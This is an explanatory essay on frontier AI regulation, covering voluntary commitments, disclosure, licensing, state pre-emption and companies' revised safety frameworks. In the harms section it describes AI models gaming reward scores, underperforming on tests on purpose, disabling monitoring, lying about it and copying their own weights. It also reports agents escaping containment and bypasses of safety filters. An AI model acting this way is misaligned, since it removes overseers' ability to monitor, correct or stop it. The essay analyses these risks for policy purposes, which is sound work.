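# Criticisms of government approaches to frontier AI safety, and what effective regulation would need to do

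## What frontier AI is, which harms are at issue and what governments now do

Frontier AI regulation is the set of laws, company promises and official practices that governments use to try to manage the dangers of the most capable AI models. Governments first held a summit on these dangers in November 2023, at Bletchley Park in England, and almost everything they have done since is disputed. Many critics think governments rely on promises that nobody can enforce, or on agencies that lack the staff and access to check what companies tell them. A newer complaint in the United States is that officials decide which models may be released without publishing the rules they apply. Other critics think governments are already regulating too much, or too early.

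### What counts as frontier AI

A general-purpose model can handle many different tasks, such as writing text, programming and operating a computer. Frontier AI means the general-purpose models that match or exceed the most capable models of the day. The Center for American Progress gives a nearly identical definition in *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* and describes the frontier as a moving benchmark. A model that led the field two years ago is no longer a frontier model, although it can still do everything it could do then. The Center says OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind have a clear lead, while Meta, Nvidia, Microsoft and the Chinese companies DeepSeek and Moonshot AI also develop frontier models.

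An older definition, from *Frontier AI Regulation* (Anderljung, Barnhart and colleagues, 2023), covers highly capable models that "could" have abilities dangerous enough to threaten public safety on a large scale. The word "could" is deliberate, because many of the precautions the paper proposes have to begin before anyone knows whether a given model is dangerous. The definition leaves out narrow systems, such as one a chemist builds only to find toxic compounds, which the paper argues would be better handled by more targeted rules. The paper also concedes that its definition is too imprecise to put in a statute.

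The US government has since taken a third approach. Under President Trump's Executive Order 14409, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (June 2026), the director of the National Security Agency designates "covered frontier models" according to a classified test of their hacking ability. A model that was mediocre at hacking but excellent at virology could therefore be a frontier model in the ordinary sense and still fall outside the order.

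### Training, testing, internal use and release

A frontier model is developed over months, and a rule can apply at several points in that process. The timing matters a good deal, but proposals for regulation often neglect it. *AI Governance at the Frontier* (Narayanan, Ji and colleagues, 2025) compared five American proposals on why to govern, what to govern, who should do it and how. It left out when to govern because the proposals rarely discussed the sequence of their measures.

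*International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), which more than 100 experts wrote or advised on under the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, gives the fullest public description of how developers build frontier models. In the first stage, pre-training, developers feed a model enormous amounts of text, images or audio for weeks or months, on tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips. They then refine it in post-training, typically alternating this work with tests until the model behaves as they intend. A rule on training can apply before a dangerous model exists, but nobody yet knows what the model will be able to do, because some abilities appear unexpectedly. Rules on testing are meant to reveal what it can do, as far as tests can.

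Then the developer starts to use the model. Deployment can be internal, for the company's own work, or external, for customers and the public, and internal use may begin well before external release. Bengio and colleagues say that the public and policymakers know especially little about models in internal use. A law that takes effect at release does not cover this earlier period. For example, under the executive order, developers may volunteer to give the government access to a covered model for up to 30 days before they release it to other trusted partners. The company's own staff could have been using the model for months before that access begins.

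Companies release models in two main ways. A company can keep the model on its own computers and let customers use it over the internet, in which case it can still add safeguards or withdraw the service. Or it can publish the weights, the numbers produced by training that make the model work. Anyone can then download this open-weight model and run it privately, and the company cannot recall it. Even when a model stays on the company's computers, users and developers find new ways to get more out of it after release. Anderljung and colleagues therefore wanted companies to repeat their risk assessments whenever significant new information about a model's abilities emerged.

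### The harms at issue

Bengio and colleagues sort the risks of general-purpose AI into three groups. The first is malicious use, in which people employ a model to do harm: fraud, manipulation of opinion, cyberattacks, biological and chemical weapons. The second is malfunction, which runs from ordinary unreliability, such as invented facts and faulty code, to loss of control, meaning that AI systems come to operate outside anyone's control and that regaining it is impossible or extremely costly. Systemic risks, the third group, arise from wide use across society even where each system works as its maker intended. The examples are lost jobs and a weakening of people's ability to think and choose for themselves. (The European Union's AI Act uses "systemic risk" in another sense, for large-scale harm from general-purpose models, which causes endless confusion.)

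Catastrophic risk, which can arise in more than one category of this scheme, is the chance of mass death, or of very large economic or social damage, through misuse of a model or loss of control over it. Most fraud, most faulty code and a chatbot's wrong answer fall well short of that, even if the answer has serious consequences for the person who relied on it.

The misuse that worries governments most is biological. A small group that wanted to start an epidemic but had never worked with viruses would first lack skill. A model can gather scattered information, adapt it to the group's situation and help work out why an experiment failed. Help with failed experiments matters because people ordinarily learn to diagnose them only through years at the bench. Bengio and colleagues cite a study in which OpenAI's o3 model did better than 94% of domain experts at troubleshooting virology protocols.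 They also cite a trial in which models without safeguards gave people substantially more help than the internet alone on tasks that stood in for steps towards a biological weapon. Earlier trials had found little or no effect, though they used small samples and older models.

The group would next have to get past the model's safeguards. Developers train models to refuse such requests and add filters that block dangerous questions and answers, but researchers have evaded the filters by claiming a legitimate purpose or using different terms. If the model were open-weight, the group could remove the safeguards. It would still need equipment and regulated materials, and would have to do the laboratory work, which some experts consider a serious obstacle for novices. A supplier of synthetic DNA might also notice a suspicious order. If the group succeeded and released a pathogen that spread from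 person to person, withdrawing the model would not stop the spread. AI therefore affects some of these steps and not others, and the size of its effect is uncertain. In 2025, several companies released models with extra safeguards because their tests could not rule out that the models would meaningfully help novices.

Loss of control does not require anyone to intend harm. Bengio and colleagues name three conditions for it: a system has the abilities to undermine human control, it has a propensity to use them that way, and people have deployed it where it has the opportunity. For example, a company might train a model to do AI research and reward it for results that score well. Because the score is an imperfect measure of good research, training could leave the model with a tendency to raise scores by any route available, including ones the company would forbid. Researchers are familiar with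 small versions of this problem. In one experiment, they trained an agent to collect a coin that always lay in the same spot. When they moved the coin, the agent ignored it and went to the old spot.

The company tests its research model and sees nothing wrong. The tests could miss a problem because models increasingly distinguish tests from real use, and in some experiments they have scored lower than usual on tests of ability after being told that high scores would bring restrictions. The company then puts the model to work in-house, with permission to run code and use large amounts of computing power. Monitoring software prevents the model from getting a high score, so the model disables it. The model then copies its weights to servers elsewhere, so shutting down one copy no longer stops the others. Laboratory experiments have produced crude versions of these last two steps. Models told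 to reach a goal "at all costs" switched off simulated oversight and afterwards made false statements about it, and in at least one study a model copied to new servers what researchers had presented as its own weights. The damage would depend on what the copies could reach, such as power grids, financial systems or cloud computing.

No one has shown that these steps would combine outside a laboratory. Some experts consider the scenario implausible, while others take human extinction seriously as a possible outcome. Bengio and colleagues judged that the systems they reviewed could not cause such a scenario, in part because agents lost track of what they were doing during long tasks. But their evidence stops before December 2025, and agents have since become capable of much longer tasks. In August 2026 the Center for American Progress referred to numerous disclosed cases of "rogue model hacking".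 A model that breaks into a computer system has shown one of the abilities it would need to escape human control permanently, but the break-in alone is not such an escape.

The two paths require rules at different stages. The biological path usually depends on the model's release, because outsiders would otherwise have to steal it to gain access. The other path can happen entirely inside the company.

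### Six things a government can do

Government action on AI, which public debate tends to group together as "regulation", can be divided into six kinds. The easiest way to tell them apart is to follow one imagined model through all six. A company plans to put the model on its website in four weeks. Its testers have found that the model gives novices real help with dangerous virology. Filters stop most of these requests, but one tester got around them in an afternoon. The company's engineers have already been using the model for two months.

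Suppose first that the company has made only a voluntary commitment, a public promise to government that carries no legal penalty if broken. It has promised to test for biological dangers and to let an outside auditor examine its controls. Even if it breaks this promise, it may release the model on the planned day, and the government can do little except express displeasure. Six American companies signed an accord of this type at the White House in September 2026. *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development* (Rugaber, Weissert and Kinnard, 2026) reports that the president called it "morally binding".

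A disclosure duty legally requires a company to publish or report information but sets no safety standard for it to meet. Under such a duty, the company has to reveal what its tester did that afternoon, if the law asks for that kind of result, and it faces a penalty if it hides or falsifies the finding. It may still release the model, and any pressure to fix the filters comes from the people who read the disclosure.

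A safety standard sets a level of safety that the company must reach by law. If the standard required safeguards to withstand a skilled attacker for 100 hours, for example, this model would fail and releasing it would be illegal. The company does not need approval beforehand, however. It judges for itself whether it complies, and the regulator intervenes later if it suspects that the company judged wrongly.

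Under prior approval, or licensing, an authority makes that judgement instead of the company. The company may not release the model until the authority permits it, so the company has to make its case and bear the delay. A law of this kind could also cover internal use, in which case the engineers would have needed permission two months ago.

Under a halt power, by contrast, the company may go ahead unless the authority orders it to stop training, using or offering the model, so the authority has to learn of the weak filters and then decide to act. If the model is offered through a website, such an order can take effect within hours. If the company had published the weights instead, the order would stop further distribution from its own site but would not affect copies already on other people's machines.

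Finally, liability involves no special step at release. If someone uses the model to hurt people, the victims can sue, and a court decides, perhaps years later, whether the company must pay. The law still influences the release if the company's managers, lawyers or insurers consider such a lawsuit in advance.

Actual proposals mix these kinds of measure. Anderljung and colleagues wanted safety standards, reporting that would let regulators see what developers were doing, and a way to enforce the standards, for which they considered both penalties and licences. A measure's official name does not always show what kind it is. Executive Order 14409 says that it does not authorise any mandatory licence, so the Congressional Research Service, in *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026), describes its review process as voluntary. The Center for American Progress, a liberal think tank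 and a critic of the administration, says the practice that has grown up around the order is in effect a licensing system. How such a measure should be classified depends on what would happen to a company that refused to take part.

### The position in December 2026

- In the US federal government, the administration relies on the executive order, on informal control over releases and on the accord, whose signatories Hiscott and Hendrycks (2026), in *AISN #83*, list as OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, xAI and Nvidia. Congress has three serious proposals before it, one still a discussion draft, and Hashim, Irwin and Ford (2026), in *The strongest AI bills yet*, report that all three would let the government block dangerous models and that none would override stronger state laws.
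- Among the US states, California passed SB 53 in 2025, which obliges large developers to publish their safety plans and report serious incidents. New York's governor signed a similar law, the RAISE Act, in December of that year.
- The European Union's AI Act has placed duties on makers of general-purpose models since August 2025, with heavier ones for the most capable. Under the timetable that the EU adopted in 2024, the European Commission could enforce them from August 2026.
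- The United Kingdom works mainly through its AI Security Institute, a government body that researches and tests frontier models and has no regulatory powers.
- China has required since August 2023 that companies offering the public generative AI services capable of swaying opinion undergo a security assessment and file their algorithms with the authorities.

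## Whether to legislate before the harms have been observed

No frontier model has yet caused a catastrophe, so a law meant to prevent one has to be based on tests, laboratory experiments, smaller incidents and forecasts. People who agree about all of these can still disagree about when to legislate.

### The evidence dilemma

Bengio and colleagues call this difficulty the "evidence dilemma". AI systems improve quickly, while evidence about their risks is slow to appear and hard to assess. Policymakers who act on limited evidence may adopt rules that are "ineffective or even harmful", and these can become entrenched, but waiting for stronger evidence may leave society exposed to serious harm. Bengio and colleagues do not say which mistake is worse.

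Waiting alone may not produce the evidence. Pre-release tests do not reliably predict how a model behaves in real use, and developers keep much of what they know to themselves. The best systems also improve significantly from month to month, while a major law typically takes years to draft, negotiate and put into effect.

A legislature can repeal a bad rule, although it often doesn't, but it cannot reverse an epidemic. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025), a Google DeepMind paper, therefore rejects waiting for conclusive evidence when the harm would be severe, though it grants that precautions based on thin evidence are more likely to backfire. The paper would let developers postpone work on risks that depend on abilities no model has yet, because AI progress does not usually come in large jumps and researchers should see those abilities coming. This seems sensible for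 a company, which can change its own safeguards quickly, but it works badly for a legislature, which would have to see the same abilities coming years ahead.

Some researchers distrust the demand for evidence. Casper, Krueger and Hadfield-Menell (2025), in *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy*, point to tobacco around 1965 and fossil fuels around 1985, when talk of "evidence-based policy" helped to delay regulation and protect industry. The comparison is a little unfair to today's sceptics, since doctors could already measure deaths from smoking by 1965. But their recommendation that the first rules should help people identify and study the risks does not depend on it. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025) takes a similar view and counts simulations, adversarial tests and historical experience as evidence alongside observed harm. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI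 Safety Research Priorities* (2026), a summary of points on which AI researchers from many countries agree, also asks policymakers for reporting systems that generate evidence. Disclosure duties are therefore the least disputed kind of early law.

### The case for restraint

Adam Thierer of the R Street Institute, a free-market think tank, contrasts a "try-first" approach to AI with a "regulate-first" one. According to Reason's *Trump Just Released a Framework To Govern AI*, he sees the Trump administration's March 2026 proposals as try-first and a bill from the Republican senator Marsha Blackburn as regulate-first. A government could take different approaches to different systems, letting companies try first with a customer-service chatbot but hesitating over a model that helps novices make viruses.

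Dean Ball, the main staff writer of the administration's 2025 AI Action Plan, made a more careful case for waiting in a December 2025 interview with the podcast 80,000 Hours. He put the chance of superintelligence within 20 years at 80% or more. But he thought nobody yet understood the technology or its economics well enough to take big steps, and he feared that early rules would lock society into a bad arrangement.

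Ball's example was continual learning, the ability to acquire new skills while in use. Developers might achieve it by giving a model an enormous working memory, in which case the rules would need little change. Or the model might update its own weights as it worked, so that people would no longer be using the system regulators had tested. A detailed statute written for one of these could be nearly useless for the other. Ball also expected compute thresholds, legal triggers set by the number of calculations used in training, to become outdated. This seems plausible because, as Bengio and colleagues note, developers now get better results by using more computing power when a model answers, which a training threshold does not count.

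Ball's interviewer, Rob Wiblin, replied that the technology will not stop changing any time soon, and that officials learn from administering an early law. Ball conceded that some measures would be good however the technology developed. A duty to report serious incidents, for instance, does not depend on how a model learns. Concern that a statute will become outdated is therefore a good reason to keep technical detail out of it, but a weak reason not to pass one.

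Critics of regulation also warn that it protects big companies, which can spread the cost of lawyers and auditors over more revenue. *AI Risk and the Very Large Hammer* (Stout, 2026) argues that oversight of whole AI systems can shape competition in ways only loosely related to technical merit, but gives no figures. Ball feared that regulation could damage open-source AI, which he saw as a possible check on a few giant companies. He also expected groups whose jobs AI threatens, such as teachers, to take over any agency created for catastrophic risk and use it to protect themselves.

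A law can spare small firms by covering only large developers, as *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance* (Ball and Ramakrishnan, 2025) proposes. A slow approval system would also probably cost OpenAI more than it would cost a start-up two years behind. In a June 2026 essay quoted by Willison (2026), Ball argued that labs depend on the few months after release when a model is still at the frontier, so every week of waiting reduces their income.

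The danger that interest groups will capture an agency is harder to dismiss. A narrow legal mandate would help, but legislators can widen it later. Power could also become concentrated without a statute. The Stimson Center's *We Can’t Let the Mythos Moment Consolidate AI Power* (2026) raises the same concern about export controls and restricted releases.

### Regulating uses rather than models

Much of the case for restraint rests on the idea that governments should regulate how people use AI rather than the models themselves. Fraud, for example, is illegal whether or not the fraudster used a chatbot. As Ball and Ramakrishnan describe the argument, this approach leaves developers free to experiment without licences or many technical standards.

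*Regulating AI Development* (Koonin, 2026) adds a practical reason. Koonin, a physicist and former US energy official, thinks governments can and already do regulate AI in hiring, lending and medicine, but he does not think they can stop the development of more capable models. Inspectors can look for a uranium enrichment plant, but a data centre training a dangerous model looks from outside like one forecasting the weather. He argues that countries would cheat on an agreement because AI brings military advantage, and that their citizens would not give up better medicine for long. A lab that found American supervision intolerable could move abroad or publish its weights.

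Koonin makes frontier development sound easier than it is. He writes that a determined actor needs only "a credit card and a cloud account", which may be true of a modest model. But Bengio and colleagues estimate that developing a leading model costs hundreds of millions of dollars, and few organisations can spend that much unnoticed. Koonin's argument is also mainly about controlling AI worldwide, whereas a law that bound only American companies would still cover most of the current leading developers. He accepts much of this. He would require frontier labs in the United States to keep records of their models' abilities, test results and incidents, and to let a government body inspect them. He also sees merit in letting supervisors require fixes before a problem becomes a public crisis, which goes well beyond regulating how AI is used.

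Stout would focus on the point where someone gains access to a dangerous ability. Providers might watch for suspicious patterns of use and check the identity of customers who want the most sensitive functions, roughly as banks check theirs. Clear rules against particular misuses and wide use of AI for defence would address much of the remaining risk. This is a reasonable way to deal with a paying customer who plans a cyberattack. But a provider can guard a dangerous ability only after testing the model and finding it, so the scheme still puts duties on developers. It also fails for open-weight models, which people can run without dealing with a provider.

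Punishment also does little to remedy an epidemic. Ball himself made this point when he mocked the idea that being able to sue Al-Qaeda for a pandemic would be a comfort. Loss of control may involve no misuse. According to the Institute for Law & AI, or LawAI (2026), OpenAI agents escaped the closed environment meant to contain them in July 2026 and compromised the infrastructure of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Rules on use could cover such a case only if they treated a developer's own work with its models as a use, which would make them rules on development.

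### State laws and the attempts to override them

Developers also complain that laws differ from state to state. Koonin counts some 370 AI-related measures introduced in state legislatures in 2026. Londono (2026) argues in *The Good, the Bad, and the Uncertain in Senator Cantwell’s Frontier AI Framework* that these differences are costly and confusing, so a federal law should pre-empt, or override, state laws.

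The count is a poor measure of the burden on frontier developers, because it covers AI bills of every kind, many of which never become law. California and New York have passed similar laws on catastrophic risk. Ball said that California's SB 53 was a much smaller reason for him to care about pre-emption than state rules that protect occupations. Nevada and Illinois, for example, have barred chatbots from providing mental health services.

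Congress has so far refused to override state AI laws. In 2025, supporters of a temporary "pause" on these laws attached it to a budget bill, and the Senate voted 99–1 to remove it. LawAI explains in *AI Preemption and "Generally Applicable" Laws* that the provision would have virtually eliminated state laws aimed at AI without replacing them.

President Trump then tried executive action, which Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI Laws* (2026) traces over the following year. In Executive Order 14365 of 11 December 2025, he directed the attorney general to form a task force whose sole job is to challenge state AI laws, and he made states with "onerous" AI laws ineligible for certain federal broadband money. On 20 March 2026 the White House published a legislative framework asking Congress for a "minimally burdensome national standard".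 Under the framework, as Reason describes it, Congress would override state rules on AI development and stop states from penalising developers for other people's unlawful use of their models. States would keep their general police powers, zoning laws and control over their own governments' use of AI.

In July 2026 the Federal Trade Commission sought comments on a policy statement under which federal regulation would override state laws like Colorado's AI Act where the two conflicted. EPIC, a privacy group, replied that the commission has no authority to pre-empt state law. By then Colorado had replaced its act with a weaker one, before any court ruled on lawsuits from the Justice Department and Elon Musk's company xAI, so the pressure may have had some effect without a legal victory.

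None of these measures is a statute, and the dispute has moved to Congress. In June 2026 Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, proposed a three-year override of state laws, according to Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026). Their FRONTIER Act, as introduced, would stop states from placing new substantive duties on developers for risk transparency, outside audits or incident reporting. Stan (2026), in *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models*, describes a Senate draft that paired an override with a duty of care and a federal power to block models. But on 19 November Trahan called for "floor preemption", under which federal law would override only weaker state laws. Democrats will control both chambers from January, and Klaassen, Klonick and Smith (2026), in *What the Blue Wave Means for AI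 Policy*, expect the patchwork of state laws to continue.

A federal floor would not give developers the uniformity Londono wants, and someone would have to decide which state laws count as stronger. Uniformity is valuable, but it does not justify losing the only binding American rules on catastrophic risk unless the federal law is at least as protective.

### Whether waiting leaves time to legislate

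Waiting for evidence works only if the evidence arrives early enough for a government to act on it. Ball's own record is a small test of this. In 2024 he opposed SB 1047, an earlier California bill on frontier models, partly because he was not confident about the exact nature of the catastrophic risks. About a month after the bill's last amendments, OpenAI released o1-preview, a model that reasons at length before answering, and Ball concluded that superhuman programming or mathematics was near. He later supported SB 53, which California passed in 2025. His view of the urgency had changed within weeks, but the law took about another year. Ball correctly answers that California lost little, since no catastrophe occurred that SB 1047 would have prevented, but this doesn't show that a similar delay would be harmless in another case.

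Ball said in the interview that he would bet on his forecasts in financial markets but did not want to base legislation on them. He thought that 60% or 70% confidence in a forecast was too little to justify policies that affect many people. That standard suits a sweeping licensing law but seems much too strict for a cheap reporting duty, which could be worth having even if the danger were improbable.

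Other observers had little warning too. In February 2026 Bengio and colleagues reported that AI agents could reliably do some programming tasks that take a person about half an hour, up from under ten minutes a year before. By December agents often finished software tasks that would take a skilled person a day or more. According to AEI's *The Mythos Moment and the Reordering of AI Governance*, the Trump administration was "staunchly pro-innovation" until Anthropic unveiled its Mythos model in early April, and by June it was improvising controls on model releases.

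That improvisation changed the emphasis of Ball's criticism. Ball (2026), in *Leviathan Waking*, compared the United States to a country with a large drug industry and no drug regulator. Within weeks, he wrote, it had gone from a system "implausibly laissez-faire" for the risk involved to an incomprehensibly strict one, with no text that anyone could analyse. Transformer's *Government control of AI has begun* quotes his phrase for the result: "an informal, highly improvised licensing regime". In December he had mainly feared premature rules. By June he was objecting to control without rules, and conceding that the earlier system had been too lax. He had not thereby endorsed licensing. (That month he also announced that he was joining OpenAI to build a policy team, as The Cognitive Revolution's *Dean Ball, on Joining OpenAI* records, so his later views come with an interest.)

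Legislatures can act quickly when events frighten them. The FRONTIER Act went from discussion draft to introduced bill in seven weeks, a pace that *Congress Moves at Tech Pace* calls "astounding" for AI. But Gold (2026) reported in September, in *Disagreements reemerge in bipartisan AI safety talks*, that senators disagreed about how far to go, and the bill was still under revision in late November. Delays can also continue after a law passes. The EU's 2024 timetable gave the Commission enforcement powers over general-purpose models only from August 2026, and the proposed SAFE AI Act in the United States contains an 18-month delay.

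These cases are few and concern abilities more than harms. A model may gain virology capabilities years before anyone uses it to start an epidemic, if anyone ever does. Still, a government that starts drafting only after a clear warning should expect to need a year or more, and recent warnings have come at best months ahead.

### Radical optionality

*Radical Optionality*, by Winter and Bullock, proposes that governments prepare to regulate AI by building the institutions, legal authority and sources of information they would need, while avoiding heavy rules in the short term. It assumes that transformative AI may arrive within about ten years, that its benefits will probably outweigh its risks, and that it will eventually need some governance. It also assumes that nobody yet knows how best to govern it and that competent institutions take a long time to build. Both optimists and pessimists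 about AI can accept these assumptions.

For now, they would have companies report on their models, protect employees who disclose dangers, and let officials update legal definitions without a new statute. Governments would also share information with close allies, write voluntary standards for protecting model weights from theft, and learn to test models before release.

Winter and Bullock say the burden on companies would be negligible and that taxpayers would bear the cost. That is believable for whistleblower protection or hiring government scientists, but less so for testing, because their list includes mandatory regimes as well as voluntary ones, and a company that must wait for a test loses some of the weeks that Ball says it depends on. Koonin, who supports reporting duties, warns that they can become "compliance theater". Winter and Bullock also argue that, with stakes this high,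 almost anything that slightly improves the odds is worth doing, but that reasoning would justify heavy rules just as easily.

The larger drawback is political. An agency that can only gather information would still have to ask Congress for powers when it found a danger, and face the delays that preparation was supposed to avoid. To be useful in an emergency, the agency would need some powers in advance, with the conditions for using them written into law. Ball fears that interest groups would capture this kind of agency, and in its March 2026 framework the White House asked Congress not to create any new federal rulemaking body for AI.

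## Why critics distrust voluntary commitments

Without a new regulator, the Trump administration relies heavily on promises from the companies. The vice president praised this preference for working with AI companies instead of regulating them, according to Robles (2026), in *White House unveils ‘super intelligence’ executive order and industry accord*. The argument against relying on such promises does not assume that anyone is lying. It has four premises:

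1. If a frontier model causes a catastrophe, most of the harm falls on people outside the company.
2. A company that delays a model while its rivals carry on loses ground to them.
3. The company can rewrite its promise.
4. Outsiders usually cannot tell whether the company has kept it.

If all four are true, companies will tend to keep the promises that require little sacrifice and break or rewrite those that require a lot. Holding back a dangerous model is about the biggest sacrifice a company can promise.

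### An illustration with invented numbers

Suppose a company finds a dangerous ability in a model shortly before release. A delay to fix the safeguards would be worth 100 to society, because it would make a disaster less likely. It would cost the company 10 and save it 2, since a disaster would also hurt the company a little. The company would lose 8 overall, so it releases the model.

A promise to delay changes this decision only if the company would lose more than 8 by breaking it, through fines, lost customers or embarrassment. If outsiders had a one-in-ten chance of noticing the breach, the loss if they did notice would have to be more than 80.

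Now suppose that 9 of the 10 is business the company would lose to its one rival, and the other 1 is the expense of the extra work. If a law makes the rival delay for just as long, the company no longer loses the 9. Each company then pays 1 and saves 2, so both gain 1 from a rule that neither would have followed alone.

A mutual promise to delay would not have the same effect. If the rival keeps it, the company gains 9 in business by releasing anyway but only 1 by delaying. If the rival breaks it, the company loses 8 by delaying. Releasing is better for the company in both cases. The AI policy analyst Wildeford, in *The promises and perils of voluntary commitments for AI safety*, calls this a prisoner's dilemma and thinks escaping it will probably require binding rules.

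A rule that didn't cover every competitor would work less well. If a third of the lost business went to a foreign company outside the law, delaying would cost the regulated company 4 and save it 2, so it would resist again. The example also assumes everyone knows the delay is worth 100, but people tend to disagree about that value.

### Who bears the harm, and what delay costs

Companies bear more of some kinds of harm than others. Customers leave a chatbot that keeps inventing facts, so its maker has good reason to fix it. Existing law also punishes some misuse. Wildeford gives the example of a political consultant who used calls with an AI imitation of President Biden's voice to discourage people from voting in New Hampshire. Regulators fined the consultant $6 million and the company that transmitted the calls $1 million under a 1991 law, but neither had made the voice model.

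The first premise is much stronger for a catastrophe, because a company cannot lose more than it is worth. *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) describes a leaked Anthropic prospectus that set out a path to a valuation above $2 trillion and warned investors of "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity". A company with that much to lose would try hard to avoid an ordinary disaster, but its shareholders would collect the profits from a risky release and suffer only a small part of the damage if it led to a pandemic.

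The cost of delay is harder to measure from outside, but Ball says labs depend on the few months when a model is at the frontier, which suggests that the cost is large. Companies do sometimes accept costs for safety, as several did when they added extra safeguards in 2025, but adding a filter is much cheaper than withholding a model. Basu also mentions a New York Times report that OpenAI executives dismissed internal safety warnings months before the company's models began hacking outside systems. Competitive pressure could explain this, but the executives may have had other reasons, such as believing the warnings were wrong.

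### The promises of 2023 and 2024

In July 2023, seven companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta, made eight promises to the White House. Eight more companies joined that September, and Apple joined in July 2024. They promised to attack their own models in search of dangerous behaviour (red-teaming), share information about risks, protect unreleased model weights and reward outsiders who reported flaws. They also promised to label AI-made audio and images, report publicly on their models, study risks to society and apply AI to problems such as climate change. The companies intended to keep these promises until regulations covering the same issues came into force.

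In May 2024, at a summit in Seoul, 16 companies signed the Frontier AI Safety Commitments, promising to manage risk better and to be more accountable and open. This group was more international, and included Mistral from France, Samsung from South Korea and Zhipu from China. In *Silent Revision*, Zhu (2026) counts twelve developers that have since published a safety framework, a written plan saying which dangerous abilities the company tests for and what it will do if it finds them. Few such plans existed before, so the voluntary commitments did have some effect.

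In *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025) assessed whether 16 companies had kept the eight promises they made in 2023. They divided the promises into 30 yes-or-no indicators taken from the original wording, such as whether a company limits access to model weights to staff who need it. They counted only evidence that the companies themselves had published by the end of 2024. A company scored 1 on an indicator if this evidence showed that it had kept that part of the promise, and 0 otherwise. Two researchers scored every item independently and agreed on about 76% of them, and the whole team settled the rest.

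The average score was 53%. OpenAI came first with 83%, followed by Anthropic with 80%, Google with 77% and Microsoft with 73%. Apple, which had signed only five months before the cut-off, came last with 13%.

A company that scored 0 on an item may have done the work without disclosing it, since only the promise on public reporting required disclosure. The study is therefore fairly weak evidence that companies break their promises, but good evidence that outsiders can't tell whether they do. For about half of the items, a careful team with a search tool could not establish from the companies' own documents that they had kept their promises to the president.

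The differences between promises partly support the argument. All 16 companies described what their models could do, which also advertises them. Only OpenAI and Anthropic showed that they had shared non-public information with the government, and only they showed that their red-teaming had covered every risk on the list. Eleven companies scored zero on protecting model weights. (The average for that promise is 17% in the paper's abstract but 22.9% in its results, because the text lists Palantir among the zeros while the score table gives it full marks.) A sensible company would publish little about its security, so secrecy may explain some of the low scores.

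The companies did better on labelling AI-made content, averaging 92%. That average is inflated because half of them made no audio or image models and passed automatically, but the other eight still averaged 84%. Most of those eight appear to have done the substantial engineering work that labelling requires.

Some promises were so vague that no one could say what would breach them. Meta received the point for protecting children because it works with child-safety organisations, although encryption on its platforms prevents the detection of child sexual exploitation. The scores also can't show whether the promises changed anything. Members of the Frontier Model Forum, an industry association, averaged 74% and the other companies 41%, but the members may have followed these practices before making the promises. Wang and colleagues recommend that future commitments state what counts as fulfilment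 and require companies to report what they did differently as a result.

### How companies have rewritten their safety frameworks

Companies sometimes drop public promises when they become inconvenient. After staff protests in 2018, Google announced that it would not develop AI for weapons or surveillance. As Wildeford recounts, the company removed that commitment in early 2025, citing competition and a complicated geopolitical situation.

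Safety frameworks have changed faster. The table compares passages from six developers' frameworks before and after revisions in 2025 and 2026, using the texts that Zhu collected. The last column shows whether the company mentioned the change in its own account of the revision, such as a list of changes or a blog post.

| Developer and year | Before | After | Identified? |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, 2025 | Continue to give outside researchers and governments access to models | Use outside evaluators at the company's discretion | No |
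| Google DeepMind, 2025 | A model crosses the threshold if it can speed up AI progress substantially, or has done so, for example to twice the 2020–2024 rate | A model crosses the threshold if it has sped up AI progress substantially from "historical rates" | In part |
| Anthropic, 2026 | Pause training of a model that needs stronger security until the security is in place | Delay as needed while Anthropic has a significant lead over its competitors | Yes |
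| Meta, 2026 | Do not release a model with "high" risk | Release it if safeguards reduce the risk to "moderate" | Yes |
| Microsoft, 2026 | Discuss improvements to the framework every six months | Discuss them at least every twelve months | In part |
| xAI, 2026 | Deploy a model only if it is dishonest less than half the time on a particular test | Judge whether each risk is acceptable, with no number | xAI published no account |

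Some of these changes matter more than others. Microsoft's is trivial, and the standard xAI gave up was weak, since a model could have met it while lying 49% of the time. Under its old text, Meta was already supposed to reduce the risk of such a model to moderate, so the new rule is less of a retreat than it looks. Google DeepMind's change deserves more attention than it has had. The company's announcement described its thresholds as "sharpened", but the new wording drops both the number and the word "can". A model used to cross the threshold once it was able to accelerate AI research that much, but now it must already have done so, which is late for a warning.

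Zhu also tried to count such changes. The study followed 710 commitments through twelve revisions by seven developers and found 306 material changes to existing commitments. In 75% of these, the company weakened the commitment, removed it or moved it to another document, all of which Zhu counted as weakenings. The 75% leaves out 173 commitments that the companies added. With those included, a little under half of all changes were weakenings. Zhu also counted changes that strengthened a commitment in some ways and weakened it in others as weakenings, but leaving those out only lowers the 75% to 70%.

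Eight of the revisions came with an account of what had changed. These accounts did not clearly identify 64% of the material changes, though they mentioned the general subject of about half of these. They were less likely to clearly identify a weakening than a strengthening, but the difference almost disappears if mentioning the general subject counts as identifying a change. An AI model did much of the initial coding and only Zhu checked it by hand, so the percentages are less reliable than the quoted passages.

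The revisions are also the best evidence that competition affects safety decisions, because the companies wrote this into their own policies. OpenAI's 2025 framework lets the company adjust its safeguards if another developer releases a comparably dangerous system without similar protection. When Google DeepMind decides whether to deploy a model, it may now consider how much risk the model adds to that of competitors' models. Anthropic's commitment to delay applies only while it leads its competitors.

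A reasonable argument for such clauses is that withholding a model that helps people make viruses prevents little harm if another is already available. The argument is much weaker for loss of control, because each additional model that might escape adds its own danger. And if every company adjusts to the least careful one, that company in effect sets the industry's standard.

Anthropic's revision is the hardest case to judge. The company explained at length why it had dropped its promise to pause regardless of what others did, and said it wanted commitments that were "difficult but still achievable in the current environment". Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, cite this as evidence that companies can revise their frameworks more openly. But by Zhu's count, the explanation did not clearly identify 58 of the revision's 86 material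 changes, including the removal of a promise to keep a list of abilities that might need stronger safeguards.

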